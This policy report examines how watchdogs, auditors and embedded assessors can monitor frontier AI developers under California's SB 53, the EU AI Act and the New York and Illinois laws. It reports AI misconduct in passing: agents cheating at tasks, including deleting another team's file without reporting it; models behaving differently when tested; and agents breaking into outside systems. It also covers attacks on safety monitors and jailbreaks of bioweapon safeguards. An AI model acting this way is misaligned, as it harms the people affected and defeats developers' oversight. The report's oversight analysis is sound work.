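# Civil society's monitoring role after frontier AI laws take effect

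## What the frontier AI laws require and who can enforce them

Frontier AI laws impose safety and transparency duties on the companies that train the most capable AI models. California's law has applied since January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed closely similar laws that take effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has included comparable rules since August 2025, and the EU has had the power to enforce them since August 2026.

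Before these laws, the safety policies of the big AI companies, or developers, were largely voluntary promises, and it mostly fell to outsiders to notice when a developer broke one. These outsiders include journalists, academic researchers, employees who go over their managers' heads, and watchdogs, which are non-governmental groups that check developers' conduct and publish or report what they find. A broken promise used to bring a developer some bad press. Now it can also break the law, and a public official can seek a fine. This change might make the outsiders redundant or give them much more to do, depending largely on what exactly the laws require of developers and who may take a developer to court for violating them.

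### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, followed a tougher California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to have a "kill switch" that could shut a model down completely. Newsom instead commissioned an expert report, which came out in June 2025 and emphasized transparency, and he signed SB 53 that September. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds this typical of the American states, where the heaviest bills failed and the ones that passed were close to what the industry was already doing. The findings that open the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) similarly credit the major developers with voluntarily adopting safety frameworks, and justify the law by the patchy reporting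 of some of them.

A developer's duties depend on its training compute and its revenue. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers. Other frontier developers must still publish a basic report on their models, report serious incidents and refrain from false statements, but the clause that sets fines covers only large frontier developers.

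Training compute is a rough measure of danger. A model trained with compute below the law's threshold is not covered, however capable it is. The California Legislature foresaw some of this and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. One criterion for that review is whether someone other than the developer can verify that a definition applies. This is currently hard because the developer knows how much compute it used, while everyone else has to estimate.

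Most of the safety duties hang on one phrase, "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm in a single incident: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The model also has to be doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
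- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This is a high bar. Information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form doesn't count, nor does a fall in a company's share price. The harm must also come from a "single incident". If a model swindled 200,000 people out of $10,000 each in separate frauds over a year, the total would be $2 billion, but a court could well treat the frauds as 200,000 incidents of $10,000. Discrimination, privacy violations and a chatbot's harm to one vulnerable user all fall outside the definition, however common they are, so a watchdog concerned with them has to rely on other laws.

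Before a large frontier developer releases a new model, it must have a safety framework on its website that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The Act lists ten topics for the framework. They include the capability thresholds at which the developer would treat a model as potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, its protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and its handling of risks from models it uses in-house. The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

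A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on or before the day it releases a new model. The report includes basics such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can put all this in a system card, the long technical document they usually issue with a new model, and may redact some material, such as trade secrets.

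The developer's duties continue after release. It must tell the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, which the Act defines as any of four kinds of serious event. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It must also send Cal OES a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, but a reasonable statement made in good faith does not break this rule, even if it turns out to be wrong.

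A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. For outsiders, the most important of these duties is to comply, and failing to do so is a violation in itself. Each developer therefore writes rules that legally bind it. The state lists the topics the framework must cover but does not set the level of risk that is too high or the tests that a model must pass.

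Suppose one developer promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model before release for its ability to help with bioweapons, and another writes that it "considers external testing where appropriate". If both then release a model without any outside testing, the first has broken the law, but the second very likely hasn't.

Holding developers to their own frameworks may reward vagueness, and the Act only partly addresses this. The attorney general can seek a fine when a developer fails to publish a "compliant document", so a framework that omits one of the ten required topics can be challenged, but one that covers all ten vaguely would be much harder to challenge. Developers can also rewrite their promises without anyone's approval, though they must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. The same conduct can therefore be illegal for one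 developer and legal for another, or become legal for a developer after it revises its framework. Checking for a violation requires the version of the developer's framework that was in force at the time.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act sets more of the requirements in the law itself. Article 53 applies to developers that offer a general-purpose AI model in the EU, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, these developers need technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for developers of the most capable class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents,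 and protect the model against cyberattack.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The Commission can also designate models below that level, and there is no revenue threshold. CSIS concludes that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law. The risks they cover include large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights, which SB 53 leaves out.

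A duty to mitigate risk is firmer than a duty to describe one's approach to mitigating it, but it is also very general, and the Code of Practice is meant to fill in the detail. Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission, and it came out in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A developer that signs and follows the Code can use it to show that it meets Articles 53 and 55. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance some other way. Under the safety and security chapter, signatories write their own safety framework and a report on each model, and send them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers. So in Europe, too, developers write much of the detail themselves, although a regulator can read it and object.

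When the Commission listed the signatories in August 2025, they included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the big Chinese developers were absent from the list. (The Commission has since endorsed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. It has a confusingly similar name and does not deal with these duties.)

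The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that came onto the EU market on or after that day. Older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when, as Wilson Sonsini explains, it gained formal powers to demand documents, examine models and impose fines. A watchdog with a complaint about a particular model therefore first has to check when the developer put it on the EU market.

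### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was at first quite different from SB 53 but is now nearly the same. The first version of the bill required developers to have third parties evaluate their models. That requirement met fierce opposition and was gone by the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025. She attached a memorandum complaining that the text lacked "adequate specificity", and she agreed changes with the legislature. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the two states now require identical frameworks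 and transparency reports and use the same definition of catastrophic risk.

New York's law differs from California's SB 53 mostly in how it is administered. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California. New York also requires them to register with a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The department has broad power to make rules, which it might eventually use to narrow developers' freedom in writing their frameworks. Cal OES has no comparable power under SB 53.

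Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the portal opened on 10 November. Large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois went further than the other two states, notably by requiring a yearly independent audit in SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as the biggest departure from the other states' laws. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. SB 53 still requires developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but a developer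 can comply by reporting that none did.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers need not have a framework or hire an auditor until 1 January 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor has access to unredacted documents and writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied, including any material deviations and the reasons for them. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy.

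Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the Illinois audits "safety audits" of frontier models, which oversells them a bit. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer met its duties on frameworks and reports, including the duty to follow its own framework, so a developer whose framework promises little can pass without doing much. Still, an independent auditor will have seen the redacted material, which neither California nor New York requires.

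### Who can bring a case

| Law | Who enforces it | From when | Maximum penalty | Can private parties sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Attorney general | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | No, except employees in risk-related roles who suffer retaliation |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | European Commission, through the AI Office | 2 August 2026; for models on the market before 2 August 2025, generally 2 August 2027 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher | The Act creates no claim for damages; consumer organisations may have a limited route |
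| RAISE Act (New York) | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Attorney general; the state's emergency management agency for missing registrations | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations; $1,000 a day for a missing registration | Not under the Act |

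The American fines are small relative to large developers' revenue. A developer that only just qualifies as large, with $500 million in revenue, would pay at most 0.2% of it for a violation of SB 53. For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, the EU maximum is €300 million, around a hundred times the top American fine for a single repeat violation. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, so a developer that repeated a false statement in ten documents might face one fine or ten, but even ten would total at most $10 million. If SB 53 deters anyone, it is probably less because of the fines than because an attorney general could publicly announce that a developer broke its own safety rules.

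The last column matters most to watchdogs. Even with perfect evidence of a violation, a California group could not sue under SB 53 and would have to persuade the attorney general to do so. The same will be true in New York and Illinois. Europe may be an exception, because Article 110 of the AI Act adds the Act to the list of laws that approved consumer organisations can enforce through collective actions in national courts. But those actions are for infringements that harm consumers as a group, and a missing safety evaluation does not easily fit that description.

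### Federal attempts to override the states

The federal government could still override the state laws. It has no binding frontier safety law of its own. According to CSIS, its June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to models before release. It has put more effort into stopping the states from regulating AI. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. That December President Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national standard to replace the state rules. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement under which federal regulation would override state AI laws wherever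 they conflict.

None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) pointed out on 29 November. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has argued at each step that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to cancel state law. No court had settled the question by then, but pressure can lead a state to change its law without a ruling. After xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, the state replaced it with a weaker version in May 2026, before a judge had decided either case.

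Congress could settle the matter and already has a bill to consider. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered the first draft in June, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. That draft paired a three-year limit on state laws with federal duties, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says include transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. By July the two lawmakers had introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. SB 53 and the two similar laws consist largely of such obligations.

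In November Trahan proposed a softer version, "floor preemption", which would let a state law stand wherever it protects people more than the federal one. It is unclear who would decide which law is more protective. The legislative tracker PolicyRisk notes that the bill would also exempt the assessment reports sent to the federal regulator from freedom of information requests.

Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so the bill's fate now depends on them. As of early December 2026, SB 53 remains fully in force, and the New York and Illinois laws are due to take effect on schedule. Every large frontier developer in California has the same duties and answers to the same attorney general, and the AI Office has a similar role in Europe. This raises the question of what is left for outsiders to do.

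## How outsiders compare and check developers' published safety documents

Most outsiders start by reading what developers publish. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, before any law required it. A mismatch between a framework and the developer's conduct can now be a violation, but SB 53 sets up no inspections to detect one. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

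### What the public can and can't read

Under SB 53, anyone can read a large developer's safety framework, its justification for any material change to the framework, and the transparency report for each new frontier model. The public can't read the incident reports and internal-use risk summaries that developers send to Cal OES. The California Legislature exempted both from the state's public records law, along with employees' reports of violations, so journalists who request them should expect a refusal. Even within Cal OES, only staff with a specific need may see the internal-use summaries.

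An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their risk assessments for internally used models. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, amendments replaced this requirement with confidential summaries. The change was a real loss for watchdogs because developers often use a model in-house well before they release it, and a model they never release doesn't need a transparency report.

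Developers may redact what they publish where this is necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the kind of material they removed and justify removing it, as far as they can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A reader should therefore be able to tell that something is missing from a section on bioweapon tests. But only someone with the original can judge whether the developer needed to remove it, and the Act gives outsiders no right to see the original. The five-year rule mainly helps the attorney general. If a case opens in 2029 over a document from 2026, the full text should still exist.

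The public sees less in Europe, where signatories of the Code of Practice need to publish only summaries of what they send to the AI Office, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The French developer Mistral is a signatory, yet the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gives it the main advice of publishing a full safety framework. The AI Office may well have a framework from Mistral that outsiders haven't seen.

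### Checking a promise, step by step

Neither law sets out a procedure for outsiders to check compliance, but the work has a natural order, which a typical promise from OpenAI can illustrate. In its 2025 safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to work with outside organisations on independent evaluations of its models "when available and feasible". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes this next to similar lines from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which both promise external evaluations "as appropriate".

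The watchdog starts by saving a dated copy of the framework and of every later version, because a developer may remove thresholds that its model has already exceeded. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose hacking skills exceeded the draft's thresholds. The final framework, published in August, omitted them, so someone who read only that version could not tell that Grok 4 had exceeded them.

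Outsiders also have to check the right document. Anthropic's best-known safety policy is its Responsible Scaling Policy, but in December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. Breaking a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy would embarrass Anthropic, but it probably wouldn't violate the law's duty to comply with a framework.

Next, the watchdog rewrites the promise as a statement that can turn out false. For OpenAI, this might be "At least one organisation independent of OpenAI evaluated each new frontier model before release, unless no evaluator was available or the evaluation wasn't feasible." This wording involves some interpretation, since OpenAI didn't write "each" or "before release". The exception requires more, because it's unclear whether a rushed release date would make an evaluation infeasible. The watchdog should settle such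 questions before it looks at any particular model, or it will be tempted to choose whichever interpretation produces a violation.

Then it compares the statement with the model's transparency report, which has to cover the role of outside evaluators. Suppose the system card for a new OpenAI model describes outside tests of its hacking skills but none of its ability to help with bioweapons. OpenAI would still have kept its promise, because the promise didn't mention particular risks. If the card described no outside tests, there would be a gap between the promise and the card.

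The watchdog records the gap, along with the exact wording of the promise, the framework's date, the model's release date and the relevant passage of the system card. It should mark the verdict as "unclear" for now, because OpenAI promised outside evaluation only where it was available and feasible.

The last step is to ask OpenAI which evaluators it approached and why none of them tested the model, using the contact method that a transparency report must provide. OpenAI doesn't have to reply, but a reply would matter legally because SB 53 bans large developers from making misleading statements about their own compliance. If OpenAI answered that no evaluator had been available, and two evaluators then produced emails offering to do the job, the watchdog would have evidence worth sending to the attorney general. OpenAI could still defend itself under the exception for reasonable statements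 made in good faith.

Many checks will probably end with the result "unclear". Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for the biggest decisions, such as whether to pause development, and often don't make clear who has the final say. They also note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a developer violating its own framework under SB 53.

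### Scorecards and trackers

Several groups compare developers with one another, which is easier than proving a violation. Stelling and colleagues did the most detailed comparison of safety frameworks, for the nonprofit SaferAI. They scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries like aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the developer states the maximum risk it will accept, such as a number of deaths from a biological attack. On each criterion, a framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 50% if it covers it moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% if it could hardly do better. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

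The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on these, and its average of 34% was the highest overall score. The median was 18%.

These low scores are measured against a standard that Stelling and colleagues themselves call aspirational, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean that it does a third of what it should. I would instead compare developers with what others already do, as Stelling and colleagues also did. They combined the best score that any developer achieved on each criterion, which gave 54%. A developer with the median score could therefore triple it by copying its competitors. There was little to copy on some subjects, since all 12 developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and almost all scored zero on finding kinds of risk that nobody has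 yet thought of.

SaferAI's 2024 ratings covered everything a developer had published, including system cards and research papers. It narrowed the second round to frameworks because big companies publish more, and because a system card describes what a developer did once rather than what it has promised to keep doing. The results have two caveats. SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third, as the study discloses. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

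The Future of Life Institute's index is much broader. For the July 2026 edition, a panel of seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, including safety frameworks, whistleblowing policies, benchmark results and military work. The panel used public documents and a survey that five developers answered. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, before the EU could enforce its rules. Each panellist decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute publishes only the averages, so outsiders cannot reconstruct a grade. The grade also partly measures agreement with the institute, because two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a developer answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised.

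| Developer | Framework score, 2025: Stelling and colleagues | Overall grade, July 2026: Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C (2.28) |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | F (0.65) |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | 11% | Not graded |
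| Naver | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded |
| Z.ai | No published framework | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No published framework | D- (0.87) |
| DeepSeek | No published framework | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | No published framework | F (0.33) |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead both columns, but Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to wording. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments to model threats and monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". Google DeepMind does better when graders also count its safety research and model documentation.

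The Midas Project, a small American watchdog that in 2026 accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, runs trackers rather than scorecards. Its Watchtower records changes to developers' safety policies, which does much of the archiving. Its Seoul Tracker records whether companies kept the promises they made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, including a promise to publish safety frameworks. Six of those companies, including Mistral and Z.ai, still hadn't published one when SaferAI did its scoring.

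None of these comparisons measures compliance with the law. The Midas Project's trackers come closest because they track whether developers kept or changed their promises, but the Seoul promises were voluntary. SaferAI measures how much a framework commits the developer to, and the Future of Life Institute mostly measures how good the developer's safety practices are. A developer with a framework like Cohere's could follow it fully and still score 8%, while Anthropic could score 34% and be in breach. An attorney general can't do much with a low score unless it reveals that one of the ten required topics is missing. The appendix is probably the most useful part of SaferAI's study for checking compliance, because it quotes and discusses the relevant passage for each of the 780 combinations of developer and criterion.

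Scorecards catch developers that weaken or drop their promises, which a compliance check misses if the developers keep the promises that remain. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to dangerous limits. Axios wrote in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that this suggested the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. SB 53 allows such retreats if the developer publishes and justifies them.

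### Testing the models instead

All these comparisons rely heavily on what developers write about themselves. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026, compares how the developers' models behave. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests, run new models through them and publish the results. They started with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models.

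*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. A single grade for Google would hide the difference between Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in 8.0% of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had the worst result at 62.8%.

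Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse are much closer to the catastrophic risks SB 53 covers than deleting a colleague's file is. They measure how often attempts to trick a model into helping with such weapons succeed. For biological weapons, the rate was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. Even at the lower rate, someone who tried 24 times would have about even odds of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. A result like this could matter legally if the developer had claimed in its transparency report that its safeguards were nearly unbreakable.

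Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. This protects the results from developers who might train for the test, but it also prevents other researchers from repeating the test. Gray Swan also sells AI security products, so its customers may include companies whose models it ranks, though it has published an independence policy.

There is a deeper problem with testing models from outside. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the results will look the same as those of a model that always behaves well. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, conclude that behavioural tests can show that a dangerous capability is present but can't show that a hidden objective is absent. They rate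 SB 53 among the laws with the widest gap between the claims developers have to make and what independent verifiers can check. (They go a bit far in describing the law as toothless, listing civil penalties among the things that California dropped. SB 53 has fines, just small ones.)

Examining a model's internal activity may help. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which simple classifiers used this activity to detect 95–99% of a model's deceptive answers, while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. But outsiders can run such a classifier on a closed model only if the developer gives them access to its internals.

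### What changes when an assessor sees more

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how much access can matter. In the redacted 186-page public version, the company argued that there was little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning its models pursuing aims it didn't intend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the internal version.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. However, the reviewers thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker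 than the public evidence suggested.

A watchdog could have read all 186 public pages carefully and still overrated Anthropic's monitoring. That doesn't make the redactions improper, since a detailed account of how a model evades a monitor could help an attacker. But the details with the strongest case for secrecy can also be the ones that would change an outsider's assessment.

Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data, as well as the private report, for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low. It also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research, but could not be more definite even with this access. Safety frameworks tie safeguards to thresholds like this one, so anyone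 checking compliance needs to know when a model crosses them.

Outside review can improve the public record too. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Sometimes just preparing for a review improves the record. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a batch that its own search for security incidents had missed. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the batch contained a fourth case of a Claude model getting into someone else's systems without permission.

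METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. SB 53 requires developers to justify their redactions but doesn't require anyone independent to confirm that the missing text is unimportant.

### Audits and embedded assessors

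In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of access should become routine. They say publication alone can't justify trust in a developer, because many relevant details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. Under their proposal, auditors would verify developers' claims and judge developers' practices against the companies' own policies, the law and industry standards. The proposal has four levels of assurance, and level 1 is about the best that happens now. At level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors would see more private information and take less on trust. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer, but nobody yet knows how to do an audit at level 3 or 4.

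A compliance review would be more modest. The reviewer takes the developer's framework as given and checks whether the developer followed it, using internal records that a watchdog never sees. In the OpenAI example, a reviewer could look up whether anyone had contacted an outside evaluator. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are roughly compliance reviews.

Charnock and colleagues propose going further by having assessors work in the developer's offices with about the same access as its staff. Regulators have long done this in banks and nuclear plants. METR tried it at Anthropic in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating a break-in by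 its agents. That visit was less satisfactory because the investigators couldn't query the model involved and had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded assessors. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the assessors work continuously, publish a detailed report at least every quarter and take serious unresolved concerns to the developer's board. If the board fails to act, the assessors would eventually take those concerns to the government.

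For now, the developer decides which outside reviewers get access and on what terms. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but METR wrote the review knowing that Anthropic could block it. The terms for the November review were better because Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information.

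Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the people it assesses, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. A financial auditor with similar ties might have to step aside. Still, Gyges's conclusion seems too strong, because METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in May, October and November and found gaps in its monitoring. Gyges is right that METR can't insist on anything, and Anthropic can decline to arrange another review if it dislikes the next one.

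Mandatory audits would only partly solve this. The Illinois law requires a developer to have an auditor, but the developer still chooses and pays that auditor, who has a reason to be lenient in order to be rehired. Brundage and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, other ways of paying for audits, and a body that audits the auditors. Europe's Code of Practice also calls for qualified independent evaluators.

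### Finding out whether a model is covered

A compliance check can also fail because outsiders can't confirm that a model is above SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. A common estimate of the operations used in the main training run is 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (small chunks of text) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations, which is just below the threshold, but 12% more data would put it above. Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter or token counts, and outside estimates can easily be wrong by far more than 12%.

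On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. Whether most of these models fall outside SB 53 depends on how one counts the operations.

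The Act counts the compute used in the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered, although neither stage reaches the threshold alone. Kaplan's figure therefore shows whether the model is covered only if it includes everything the Act counts. The Act also doesn't mention some potentially large uses of compute, such as having an older model write training data for a new one, so two people could honestly calculate different totals.

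Even if most Claude models are below the threshold, a single model above it would make Anthropic a frontier developer, and it would need a framework. But the duties to publish a transparency report and to report incidents apply only to frontier models. The Act encourages developers to report incidents with smaller ones but doesn't require it. If a watchdog complained about a missing transparency report, the developer might therefore reply that the model didn't need one, and the watchdog would have no way to check. This will probably happen more often as developers get better at training capable models with less compute.

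A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall outside SB 53 but exceed the EU's lower threshold. The AI Office can demand the developer's records and calculate the training compute itself.

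## How incident reporting works and what it missed in 2026

Incident reports cover what went wrong, including inside the company, while safety frameworks and transparency reports cover what a developer plans to do and what it found before a release. Under SB 53, incident reports go to Cal OES rather than to the public. The biggest test of this system so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California officials concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report the break-in.

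### From an event to a report in California

SB 53 requires a report only for a "critical safety incident", which has to be one of the following:

- someone accesses, changes or steals the weights of a frontier model without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
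- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these four can apply before anyone is harmed. If spies copied the weights of OpenAI's best model and nobody got hurt, OpenAI probably wouldn't have to tell Cal OES. (The list in the Act's whistleblower chapter also counts a theft of weights that leads to property damage.) Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that under a law like this the government mostly learns of disasters it would have heard about anyway. New York and Illinois copied the four definitions, so New York's 72-hour deadline will bring in reports faster but won't cover more kinds of incidents.

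The 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, but the Act doesn't define discovery. In a company with thousands of staff, that could mean the day an engineer notices something odd or the day a manager understands it. The 24-hour warning for imminent danger may reach the police before Cal OES learns of the incident.

The report can be very short. California law requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to name the cause or the victim, or explain how it will prevent a repeat. If it learns more later, it may amend the report but doesn't have to.

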